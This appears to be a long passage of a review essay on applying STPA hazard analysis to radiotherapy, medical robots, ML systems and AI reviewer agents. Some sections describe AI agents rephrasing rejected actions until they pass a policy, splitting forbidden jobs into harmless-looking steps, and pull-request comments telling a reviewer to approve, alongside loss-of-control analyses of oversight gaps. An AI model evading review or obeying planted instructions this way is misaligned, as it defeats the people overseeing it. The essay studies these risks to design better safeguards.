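STPA is still unusual in radiotherapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 hazard analyses of X-ray treatment. About three-quarters used FMEA and only six used STPA.

In radiotherapy, an FMEA team scores each way a treatment step could fail for occurrence (O), severity (S) and difficulty of detection (D), usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

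RPN = O × S × D

The team then looks for remedies for the failures that score above a cut-off. The scores rank the failures by priority, which STPA doesn't do. But the scores are judgements, and the review warns against comparing them between hospitals. The cut-offs also vary widely, with 100 and 125 the most common.

Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, compare a published FMEA of a radiotherapy machine with their own STPA. One failure in the FMEA was misidentifying a patient when calling them in for treatment, which could expose the wrong person to radiation. Its score of 84 was too low for a hospital using either of the two common cut-offs to prioritize it on its score alone. The FMEA listed the cause as "lack of attention".

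The STPA gave five scenarios for the same mistake:

- A patient with a similar name answers "yes" when the operator calls the other one.
- The patient can't hear the operator, can't speak or doesn't share the operator's language.
- The order of patients changes at the last minute, and nobody tells the operator.
- The operator believes that somebody else, such as the receptionist, has already checked the patient's identity.
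- The intercom is broken.

The receptionist scenario involves the same diffusion of responsibility that can affect two AI reviewers. If the operator is relying on a check that may not have happened, the hospital needs a record of who checked and when, whereas telling the operator to be more careful is the obvious remedy for inattention. Yamaguchi and Thomas also propose a lock that keeps the machine from starting until the patient's wristband matches the treatment file.

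The contrast partly reflects how much effort went into each analysis. FMEA can also produce several causes for each failure, and one analysis in the review lists 165 causes for 57 failures. Yamaguchi worked with Thomas, one of STPA's developers. They found 99 UCAs but report only ten causal scenarios, so they didn't analyze most of the UCAs as fully as the wrong-patient example.

An earlier comparison concerned a new form of radiosurgery that omits the usual planning scan. In *Application of systems and control theory-based hazard analysis to radiation oncology*, Pawlicki, Brown and colleagues identified 83 UCAs and 472 causal scenarios. The review lists these beside 132 failures from an FMEA, eight of which scored above a cut-off of 300. The totals are weak evidence of which method is better, because one failure can have many causes.

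The scope of the two analyses is more informative. Pawlicki and colleagues, who included Leveson, modelled ten control loops that extended to hospital management and the companies that service the equipment. An analysis of the treatment steps alone could show that a physicist might skip a check. Including management lets analysts also examine who decided how many patients that physicist would see in a day. According to Foote and colleagues, the 2016 study concluded that nobody should expect the two methods to give the same results. It found STPA useful for new systems, where people don't yet know how things fail.

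*Using a systems-theoretic approach to analyze safety in radiation therapy* (Silvis-Cividjian, Verbakel and Admiraal, 2020) compares STPA with an FMEA designed for healthcare, and none of its authors developed STPA. Two radiotherapy experts and a software engineer applied STPA to an established treatment that already had such an FMEA. They found 142 UCAs, which covered the FMEA's hazards and some new ones, and analyzing some of the new ones led to useful remedies. The team had the advantage of working after the FMEA was done, but the study is still some evidence that STPA's results don't depend on its inventors.

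### Why the checks pile up

Hospitals tend to respond by adding work, whichever method they use. In the review, 62% of studies recommended new or changed procedures, 54% recommended more checks and 44% recommended training. None discussed removing a safeguard against a failure that had turned out to be unimportant. The professional task group that introduced these methods to radiotherapy had instead wanted hospitals to drop ineffective tests and concentrate on the ones that matter.

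In their review, Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest that adding a check is quicker than redesigning a process, and that a hospital can't change the software inside a machine it has bought. The new duties in Boston fit this pattern. Foote and colleagues also cite a 2024 STPA of Ethos that instead recommended reducing the number of staff needed for treatments and training those staff adequately.

The same temptation exists with AI agents, and is probably stronger because adding another reviewer may take only a new prompt. A company that rents the model behind its worker agent is also in the hospital's position, since it can add checks around the model but can't redesign it.

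### Building the checks into the machine

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) are still designing their machine, so they have more options. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* describes their two-armed robot, which holds patients who are too weak to hold themselves in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold them because of the radiation. The radiographer approves the robot's planned movements and triggers the X-ray, so much of the radiographer's job is reviewing.

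The team used STPA for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. It used another method, SHARD, for technical faults. SHARD applies a short list of guide words, such as "omission" and "early", to each step. Most of the radiographer's unsafe actions were approvals given too soon or with too little scrutiny. Training could address some of these, but the team changed the machine's requirements so that safety would depend less on perfect timing.

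| Unsafe action | What the machine must do |
|---|---|
| The radiographer accepts the patient's posture before it is steady | Wait for a minimum period of stability before planning a movement or allowing an X-ray |
| The radiographer triggers the X-ray too early | Keep the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms |
| The patient moves unexpectedly | Check the posture, the planned movement and the patient's readiness again before continuing |
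| The radiographer trusts an automatic reading too much | Show that the reading is provisional until someone confirms it |

These requirements put checks around a human reviewer, and they would suit an AI reviewer equally well. For example, software could reject an approval while the worker is still editing its proposal. Another requirement is that no single user action can start a movement or an X-ray. Requiring a second confirmation could help if it comes from another source, but one hurried person may confirm twice without checking.

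The robot is a prototype that the team has tried on a weighted mannequin and a colleague. Stefanakos and colleagues have not yet verified that the locks and waiting periods work as intended, or tested them with patients.

### When the clinician reviews an AI

In computer-aided diagnosis, an AI model proposes a diagnosis from medical images and a clinician has to verify it. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to this arrangement and identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. The clinician can fail by accepting the AI's answer without verifying it or by ignoring the AI altogether. The paper derives six design guidelines from this analysis, including showing how reliable the system is and pointing out when its explanations conflict.

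The analysis starts from weak hazards. For example, "the clinician relies too heavily on the AI" is as vague as "check that this is safe". A better hazard would be that a patient's record contains a diagnosis no clinician has checked against the image. The constraint could then require the clinician to record a reading of the image before seeing the AI's answer.

The proposed interface has a related problem. It uses different techniques to explain the AI's diagnosis and scores how well they agree. Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or less as a warning that the explanation may be unreliable. In their test on 40 images of skin lesions, the average score for the two techniques that highlight parts of the image was 0.13 with little variation, so nearly every image would have carried the warning.

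The paper's example of a case that deserves a second look is an unusual mole that the AI confidently called a melanoma. The case scored 0.363, well above that average. Two other techniques, which compare the concepts behind a diagnosis, agreed much better, averaging 0.70. People soon learn to ignore a warning that is almost always on, though no clinicians have tested the interface yet.

### What a checker needs besides a duty

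Foote and colleagues also recorded why each UCA might happen, and 12 causes recurred. The most common were distraction or accidental omission (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%), which together made up more than half of the 2,026 entries. The figures are the team's judgements about what could go wrong, not counts of real incidents, but those judgements came from people who do the work. The hospital could not remove any of these causes just by wording the duty better.

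Time is the hardest of these to provide. A physicist may know exactly what to check and still skip something while a patient lies on the table and four colleagues wait. Each additional check leaves less time for the ones after it, so a hospital that responds to rushing by adding reviews may make the rushing worse. The meeting before treatment and the peer review afterwards partly avoid this problem because they take place outside the busiest period.

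Designers may limit an AI reviewer's time or how much text it can process, even though it won't feel hurried. They should therefore determine how long each duty takes when done properly, and what happens to the action if the reviewer runs out of time. Testing the reviewer on realistic cases before it starts work, and again whenever its duties change, is roughly equivalent to training.

Omission is easier to deal with. The staff in Boston found checklists helpful for tasks with many manual steps, and software can enforce a checklist by rejecting any approval that leaves an item blank. However, a completed checklist doesn't show whether the reviewer had evidence for each answer or just wrote "yes".

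## Early uses on machine learning systems and AI agents

People who build machine learning products often can't list the commands in their systems or agree on what would count as harm, as analysts in aviation and radiotherapy usually could. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes practitioners who look for social and ethical risks case by case, often without understanding the models in their own products, because the models are complex and poorly documented. Practitioners had asked for a more systematic approach, and earlier research on their views suggested that safety engineering could provide one, but only if companies changed how they work.

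### Looking outside the model

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA and FMEA on text-to-image models. They covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other models in a product, and using the product to make art. Analysts usually work for the company that builds the system and already know it, but these researchers first had to learn about it through workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had built, evaluated or released such models.

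The researchers left both methods unchanged to see whether procedures used for aircraft and factories would find social and ethical problems without specific instructions to look for them. Both methods did, and many of the problems came from interactions between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams. Finding these problems took little knowledge of the image model.

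That is encouraging for a company that rents the model behind its reviewer agent and can't inspect it. But it isn't evidence that STPA is better than FMEA, because the same researcher led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and ideas from one could easily carry over into the next.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then applied STPA to three systems with very different models.

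| System | Type of model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies (Netherlands) | Linear regression, a weighted sum that a person can read | A clinician |
| Insulin dosing through an artificial pancreas (Canada) | Reinforcement learning | The model, with nobody approving each dose |
| Image generator for storyboards | Large generative model | An artist, who uses it as a tool |

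The four steps carried over, with adjustments for models that are hard to interpret, act without supervision or produce complicated output. Rismani and colleagues wrote up the adjustments as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They say it lets analysts find hazards that build up from several separate problems, take account of social causes of harm, trace each harm to someone who could reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards.

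Tracing harms to people is the benefit that matters most for dividing up duties, and the refill clinic's tables traced them in much the same way. But all four benefits are the researchers' own judgments about analyses they did themselves. They also note that people disagree about what counts as a loss, which rarely happens in aviation. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether training an image generator on an artist's work harms the artist. Analysts can record that disagreement in step one of STPA, but the method gives them no way to settle it.

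### Finding a command inside a neural network

Insulin dosing raises a more technical problem. Reinforcement learning trains a network to follow a policy, a rule for turning each observation into an action. A drone's policy, for example, makes a long series of small adjustments, none of which is by itself a command to avoid a tree. An analyst at step three therefore has no obvious control action to write in the table.

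The Air Force team that tested the XQ-58A assumed that the network could do anything and analysed the controls around it. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the mission into phases and treats the job in each phase as a control action. Its example is a small simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone has to take off and fly to a point, avoid obstacles, and land. The network learns the whole mission at once, and the analysts then test it on each job separately.

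They list four UCAs for obstacle avoidance: the drone might not avoid an obstacle, swerve when nothing is there, react too late, or turn too weakly to keep a safe distance. They classify the weak turn under duration, although Leveson and Thomas would classify it under "provided".

Nobody can read the causes of these actions from the network, so step four becomes an experiment. The analysts change the conditions and see when the drone starts to fail. They propose adding noise to the sensors, delaying the drone's responses and thickening the fog, but report results only for wind and for different obstacles. With a cluster of three trees in place of one, the success rate fell from 100% to 90%. Wind made a larger difference:

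| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate in avoiding the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. That conclusion is generous, because a 95% success rate in a test of 20 flights means that one flight failed. Even without wind, the drone came closer to a tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, which their own list defines as a hazard. They later added windier training and a penalty for flying too close, but haven't reported whether either helped.

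A reviewer agent is easier to analyse in one respect, because it has a short list of control actions, such as approve, return and escalate, and its designers don't need to search inside the model for commands. They could still use the same kind of tests. Starting from a case that the reviewer handles correctly, they could withhold one record, delay another, or place the important fact deep in a long conversation, and find out when its approvals become unreliable. This would give them an operating limit, like the drone's maximum wind speed. For example, the software might send a proposed refund to the reviewer only when the complete conversation is available, and to a person otherwise.

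### Safe systems from unreliable agents

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that when tests show an agent is unreliable, developers should work on the system around it as well as keep training it. The paper draws on the study of human error, which distinguishes between correcting the person who made a mistake and changing the system so that the mistake is less likely or does less damage. Safety engineers do both, since they expect even good staff to make mistakes.

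Bellay and colleagues take the "dirty dozen", a list of 12 causes of human error from aircraft maintenance, and look for an equivalent of each in AI agents. Fatigue corresponds to having more material than the agent can process, which can cause it to overlook safety instructions. Complacency corresponds to relying on training data when newer information is available. Lack of knowledge can come from misleading tools, since an agent has no way of knowing that a function labelled "deliver pizza" actually fires a cannon.

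Two of the examples concern reviewers directly. In the first, an agent may correctly reject an action that breaks a policy, then keep rephrasing the action until one version gets past the policy. A limit on repeated attempts, like the refill clinic's limit on returns, would stop this only if the software recognised the new wording as the same action. In the second, a forbidden job is split into steps that look harmless. A reviewer that sees one step at a time has no reason to object to any of them, so it needs the worker's plan and a history of what the worker has done.

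Bellay and colleagues suggest in a single sentence that "critic agents" could watch for such combinations. They don't discuss what happens when the critic has the same weaknesses as the worker, and a critic that has to read the whole history may well be prone to fatigue. Their short position paper reports no experiment, bases some of its examples on unpublished observations, and mentions STPA only in its keywords. It makes a reasonable case for analysing the whole system but doesn't show that STPA is the way to do it.

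### An AI tool that analyses itself

Several research groups now use language models to draft STPAs, since much of the work is filling in long tables. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out that such a tool can itself cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, writing a constraint too vague to test, or leaving no record of how it reached a result. They built a tool that performs STPA, then used it to analyse itself. Cody Fleming, a co-author, had also worked with Leveson on the aviation comparisons.

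The tool starts with a short description of a system and its likely control actions. A language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure in its own words. Ordinary code then creates four slots for every control action of every controller, one for each type of UCA. The model has to fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why that type doesn't apply. The code then adds a slot for each UCA's constraint.

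The model therefore can't skip a type, but a full set of slots can still contain poor answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it filled all 156 slots and didn't mark any "not applicable". A quarter of those slots are about duration, which means nothing for a momentary action such as emailing a report, so the model probably invented some entries. With DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, eight answers came back cut off or otherwise unreadable, and the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. Someone has to check the log to see that this happened.

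Next, eight validators check the finished analysis. These are fixed rules in code that look for things like:

- vague words in a constraint, such as "adequate" or "timely"
- a constraint that doesn't name who is responsible for it
- a safety standard that isn't on a reference list
- overconfident phrases such as "certification-ready"

If the validators find errors, an export gate blocks the PDF and the email but still writes the working files, so the engineer can see what to repair. The engineer can override the gate by giving a reason, which the tool records. This design is also sensible for a reviewer's gate, because it stops bad results from spreading without hiding them. However, the validators mostly check form. A constraint that requires braking within 200 milliseconds would satisfy the rule against vague wording even if the safe limit were 100 milliseconds.

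### Principles for the tool

Tetteh and colleagues then treated AI safety-analysis tools in general as the system to analyse. The controllers are the language model, the validators, the software that compares the answers of several models, the export gate and the engineer. Going through their control actions gave eight "governance" principles, each with a place in the code that enforces it. Four of them would suit almost any reviewer agent:

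| What could go wrong | Principle | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what the model received or answered | Log every call to the model | Adds an entry for each call |
| The model changes between runs and nobody notices | Record the exact model and version | Writes both into a record of the run |
| A report goes out with unresolved errors | Export only after the checks | Blocks the export |
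| A tampered description steers the analysis | Treat outside text as data, never as instructions | Handles the description as untrusted input |

They also wrote 21 more specific principles about the analysis itself, such as giving every constraint a testable condition and not inventing standards. In their introduction, they attribute all 29 principles to the STPA of the tool, but the derivation they give produces only the other eight.

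Tetteh and colleagues tested whether other analyses would arrive at the same eight governance principles by running the tool on its own description with two pairs of models and searching the results for matching phrases. The stronger pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered all eight, while the weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered three. The researchers take this as evidence that the principles follow from the tool's design, provided a capable model does the analysis.

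The prompt already contained all eight principles, which weakens this evidence, because the stronger pair may simply have followed the prompt better. But the prompt can't fully explain the result, since the models hardly ever produced the same principles when they analysed an emergency braking system with it. Runs in which the weaker pair had no principles in its prompt are more convincing, because it still found an average of 4.7 of the eight. The best test would have been to run the stronger pair without the principles, but Tetteh and colleagues don't report such a run.

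### A code reviewer as the system

The second AI tool that Tetteh and colleagues analysed is a code-review assistant that flags vulnerabilities in pull requests, proposes patches and controls which changes can enter the main codebase. Their analysis is probably the closest published case to an STPA of a reviewer agent. The tool's description, which they say was written independently, lists five controllers: a language model, fixed code-analysis checks, a layer that reconciles the answers of several models, a merge gate and a human maintainer.

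The description doesn't mention logs, model versions or hostile input, but the stronger pair still produced all eight governance principles for it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 140 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 232. One resulting constraint requires the assistant to treat every code change from an outside contributor as untrusted data. Another requires an audited approval for any change of model, settings or voting members.

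These are good duties, because a pull request could contain a comment telling the reviewer to approve it, and a new version of the model could judge the same code differently. However, the prompt again contained the eight principles, so it isn't very surprising that these duties appeared. They also cover how to run a code reviewer, but not which faults it should look for. Tetteh and colleagues analysed the assistant only on paper and didn't test whether an assistant with these duties would stop more of the dangerous changes.

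### Specific principles, general principles and derived ones

The most useful experiment tested whether principles in a prompt change what a model does. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 short requests for help with an STPA, each designed to elicit a particular mistake, such as making up a citation, leaving out a type of UCA or following an instruction hidden in the system description. They ran every request three times with each of five prompts and scored the 300 answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The general principles in the prompts came from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude.

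The last column of the table comes from the separate search for governance principles, with the weaker pair analysing the tool.

| Principles in the prompt | Mean safety score (0 to 2) | Governance principles found (of 8), mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 4.7 |
| General | 1.05 | 4.3 |
| 21 specific | 1.85 | 2.7 |
| General and 21 specific | 1.92 | 1.7 |
| General, 21 specific and 8 governance | 1.83 | 3.0 |

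The 21 specific principles raised the score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. General principles made no measurable difference, which is evidence against telling a reviewer only to check that an action is safe. The measured gain is probably larger than the specific principles' real benefit, though. The requests were new, but their categories (such as completeness, confidentiality and overconfidence) closely follow the headings that group the 21 principles, and the scoring rules reflect the same researchers' idea of a safe answer.

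Adding the eight principles that the researchers had explicitly derived with STPA did not measurably change the model's behaviour (bottom row). The drop from 1.92 to 1.83 could easily be chance.

Tetteh and colleagues expected this result, because most of the eight rules concern logs, records and exports, which a single answer can't affect. That explanation seems right for most of them, but it doesn't cover the rule about treating outside text as data, which some of the requests tested directly. There was also very little room for improvement above 1.92 out of 2, so the experiment couldn't have detected much of a benefit. It neither confirms nor refutes the value of STPA-derived instructions. If anything, it shows why somebody has to allocate duties before writing a prompt, since a program can log every call and telling the model to log them adds nothing.

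The right-hand column contains a result that failed to replicate. In an early run, the number of governance principles in the tool's analysis seemed to reach the full eight only with the longest prompt. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the models' random variation set as low as possible, that jump disappeared. In the first repeat, the weaker pair of models found six principles with an empty prompt and three with the full one. Much of the difference between prompts was noise. The count also depended on how much the models read and wrote. It was four for a 66-word description of the tool and eight for a 490-word one.

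Counting how many of the right topics appear in a reviewer's answer is an imperfect way to evaluate its instructions, because the count partly reflects the answer's length. A single good run is also weak evidence that the instructions work.

The number of unsafe control actions identified also varied widely by model. Five models analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing, with the same prompt and settings. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeat runs with one model usually gave similar totals. Because the code creates four slots per control action, much of the gap probably comes from how finely each model divided the system into controllers and actions, which can't be checked using the slots. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so it is unclear how many of the extra 138 were useful.

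### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a reviewer working from STPA-derived duties with one working from general instructions. The test by Tetteh and colleagues comes closest, but its model wrote hazard analyses rather than reviewing another agent's actions. The studies of the calendar agent and the warehouse robots did not make this comparison either.

A fair test would give the same reviewer model several sets of instructions of similar length: a general request to be careful, a checklist written by an experienced engineer, and duties derived from an STPA. Tetteh and colleagues give some reason to think that specific instructions work better than general ones, so beating the general request would be little evidence for STPA itself. The comparison with the checklist matters most, because nobody knows whether STPA produces better specific instructions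 than a knowledgeable person would write in the same number of hours.

The dangerous actions in the test would have to come from a source that none of the authors had seen, such as later incidents. The test would also need harmless actions, to expose a reviewer that blocks everything, and the main measure would be how many tasks the worker completed safely. Comparing whole systems would be fairer than comparing prompts alone. An STPA of the refill clinic assigned a gate to match the released order to the approved one, and a test of only the reviewers' prompts would not count that as a benefit of the method.

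### Duties that nobody owns

Someone has to write any set of instructions and keep it up to date. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA's model of a controller to list ways people could lose control of an AI system. One is that a safety constraint never reaches the person who would have to enforce it. Regulation may lag behind the technology, or the rule may be too vague to carry out. Several organisations may be able to set a rule without any of them feeling responsible for doing so. People may also agree that a limit is necessary but not on where it should be.

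The same thing can happen inside one company. The security team may expect the product team to write the reviewer's rule about customer data, while the product team assumes the model's supplier has dealt with it. Barrett and colleagues concentrate on a person controlling a system that contains AI. They don't discuss reviewer agents, and they leave interactions between AI agents for later work, but they note that STPA suits security losses as well as accidents.

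In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety case for AI oversight, a structured argument that the oversight makes a system safe enough. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examine a whole company, an imaginary AI developer whose own engineers use a coding agent. They pieced the company together from real companies' public documents and from laws. They apply three methods, each to answer a different question.

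| Method | What it can show | What public documents can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Which duties in a written plan have no named owner | Whether an owner exists inside the company |
| STPA | How a controller's commands could lead to a hazard, such as an order to stop an agent that arrives too late | Whether this happens in practice |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How controls that work as designed can weaken through ordinary use | Whether they are weakening, which takes observation of real work |

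STECA, which Fleming developed in a doctoral thesis, gave the clearest results about ownership. The public documents describe four control actions without naming anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
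- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders might reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues say that real companies may have owners for all four but not have published their names.

They found a similar gap in oversight of the gates. The documents name the mechanisms that control access, restrict commands, test code changes and confine the agent to a sandbox, but not who writes the rules these mechanisms enforce. Code review covers one change at a time, so nobody is responsible for noticing if a year of small exceptions has made the rules much looser. The documents also give a named executive the power to deploy a model internally before a full audit, but they give no matching role the power to withdraw it.

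The STPA is less useful for designing a reviewer. It covers seven control actions by three controllers, including stopping an agent, changing its permissions and writing code. Approving code isn't one of them, even though the STECA model includes both an AI code reviewer and a human one. Simplifying the control structure to keep the analysis manageable removed the decision to approve a change, so the STPA did not examine how that decision could be unsafe.

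The FRAM model includes that decision again. In it, the point where changes join the codebase depends on the developer, the agent, the monitoring system and the company's policies. A reviewer at that point reads the agent's explanation together with its code, and may confirm what the agent meant to do without judging what the code does. Anthropic withholds the worker's explanations from its reviewer for much the same reason. The monitoring system runs after the agent's session has ended, so its warning may come after the change has joined the codebase.

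FRAM also suggests that the missing owner of the rules, who would maintain the reviewer's instructions, would need to see changes to the gates and the monitoring as well, and look at them all together. Under pressure to work faster, a company may add exceptions to its permissions, delete alerts that never seem to catch anything, and leave its review requirements alone while the number of changes grows. Each decision can be reasonable, but they all reduce the margin for error.

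## How complete, repeatable and costly the analysis is

The people who maintain a reviewer's instructions must decide how far to trust the analysis behind them. If the analysts overlooked a danger, no reviewer has a duty to guard against it, and the finished tables won't show that it is missing. A second team might have written different duties for the same system, or run out of time before writing any.

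### What other methods find in the same system

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others did and many more. They add that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found its cause.

A test by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, seems to be one of these cases. It concerned an emergency system that uses a steam turbine to pump cooling water into a nuclear reactor. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, describes the test as a "blind study to test multiple methods".

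No component had failed in the real event. According to Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, the turbine's control system received its enabling signal only once the steam valve was 17% open. By then steam was already reaching the turbine, which seems to have sped up past its shutdown limit. STPA identified the unsafe command, which was to open the governor valve further when the turbine was already spinning too fast. One listed cause was an enabling signal that arrives late because the steam valve's switch is misaligned or set too high.

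An analyst looking for broken parts could easily have missed this. But Thomas lists about 14 specific causes for that one command, including a failed sensor and steam where the sensor is designed for water. An engineer who read the analysis before the event would have had to take all of them seriously. Thomas's slides also don't report how the other methods performed.

The test was blind, but it probably wasn't independent of STPA's developers. EPRI presented its hazard analysis research to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in September 2013, and the transcript, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), lists Thomas as one of EPRI's representatives. EPRI's assessment of STPA is more modest than the handbook's. Its *Digital Systems Engineering Framework* calls STPA effective at finding unsafe control actions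 in digital systems and fault trees effective at finding random hardware failures. EPRI has since combined the two methods in one called HAZCADS.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the methods under more equal conditions in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students used fault trees, FMEA and STPA on software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. They identified a significantly larger number of distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, and found it no harder to understand or use.

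That is good evidence that STPA helps beginners write software requirements. It is weaker evidence of completeness, because the measure was the number of different requirements, and a long list can still omit an important one.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found neither method clearly better. They analysed a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 of the 30 distinct hazards were common to both. The study wasn't blind, and it had no accident record to show which hazards mattered. One person with at most five years' experience in the field did the STPA.

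Still, the result doesn't fit the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. The FMEA's list includes frequent restarts of the whole system and an attacker posing as a measurement device. Neither is among the 22 hazards from STPA, probably because of what the published diagram of the car system leaves out. The diagram shows sensors, controllers and brakes, and the STPA examines 14 signals that pass between them. It doesn't show the operating system that runs the controllers, so no signal would have led the analyst to ask about restarts.

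### How one omission spreads

If a control action is missing from the control structure, it has no slots in step three and therefore no UCAs. There is then nothing to invert into a constraint or to explain in step four, so nobody gets a duty concerning that action. The omission doesn't show in the tables, which look full because they have no row for the missing action.

Suppose the designers of a coding agent list its control actions as editing files, running tests and opening pull requests, but forget that it can also start other agents. An analyst could work carefully through all 12 slots without ever asking when starting another agent would be dangerous. The reviewer would then have no duties concerning the new agents, and might not even receive their actions to review. A mistake in a later step usually does less harm. If the analyst overlooks one context for editing files, the reviewer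 still has the other duties about editing files.

STPA includes checks for omissions. In the refill clinic analysis, one of them revealed a missing duty to make sure the released order matched the approved one, even though the list of control actions had never included editing an order. But that check worked only because somebody had written the right system constraint in step one.

The software that runs an AI agent has a record of every tool the agent can call, which is a better source for the list than the designers' memory. A program can compare that record with the diagram. This would catch the forgotten tool for starting agents, but it wouldn't help much with a tool that can run any shell command.

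### Whether another analyst would get the same result

The STPA of the car system treats sensor readings, such as the signal that an object is ahead, as control actions. Leveson and Thomas would call them feedback. Another analyst using the same handbook could therefore have listed different control actions and identified different hazards.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined how stable such results are. Participants used STPA or one of two other whole-system methods, and repeated the analysis on a separate occasion. The researchers measured reliability by comparing each participant's two analyses, and validity by comparing the analyses with a reference standard. They scored both using signal detection theory, which distinguishes hits (real risks the analyst finds), misses (real risks the analyst overlooks) and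 false alarms (risks the analyst lists that aren't in the standard).

STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the three methods didn't differ significantly on either measure. STPA's longer lists were therefore not measurably more accurate. The reliability test compared each person's results only with other results from the same person, so two different analysts would probably agree even less.

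The best evidence on agreement between analysts concerns CAST, which investigates past accidents using the same accident model as STPA. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme and Stanton), 30 expert analysts did 180 hours of work, which gave 360 comparisons. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods tested, but significantly higher between analysts using CAST than between those using the other two. This counts in favour of the shared model, but analysts can probably agree more easily on why a known accident happened than on every accident that might happen.

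STPA's defenders reply that teams, not individuals, should do the analysis. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops for 59 NRC staff and concludes that a small team with varied backgrounds "can achieve consistent results". The participants also found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But Thomas led the project, and its evidence on consistency came from observation and feedback, not from measuring how closely separate teams agreed.

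Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* provides independent support for pooling people's work. It studied one of the methods that Hulme and colleagues later tested alongside STPA. Individuals performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers combined the analyses of both groups. Experts also thought some of the supposed false alarms might be credible risks. If so, the reference list was incomplete and the scores understated how well the analysts did. The same could be true of the STPA scores.

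Pooling also allows a rough estimate of what everybody missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. For two lists of hazards with n₁ and n₂ entries, of which m are on both, the estimate of the total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For the car system, this gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards. The two methods together found 30, so both may have missed about six. The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither is true here, so the estimate is useful only as a warning that the combined list is probably incomplete. If two analysts tend to notice the same obvious hazards, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

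### The project that scored almost nothing

An audit presented by Thomas and Young in March 2026 shows how far a real STPA can depart from the method. A team of talented, experienced engineers had spent several years, with government funding, applying STPA to an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The project wasn't producing the results its sponsor expected, and the audit was meant to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it. The auditors examined the documents, interviewed the people involved and scored 70 items against the J3307 standard.

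| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| N/A | Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points. Thomas and Young report that the team used STPA's terms but didn't perform most of the activities the standard requires. They attribute this to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for carrying out and checking the work. They consider the project's failure weak evidence about STPA, because the team did so little of the analysis.

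The audit could also be evidence that STPA is hard to follow. The analysts were capable and had years to work on it, yet they apparently didn't realise how much they were leaving out. If poor results are always attributed to poor execution, no result could ever count against the method. Both auditors also have an interest in that explanation, since they helped to develop STPA or its security version, and they recommend training, facilitators and certification.

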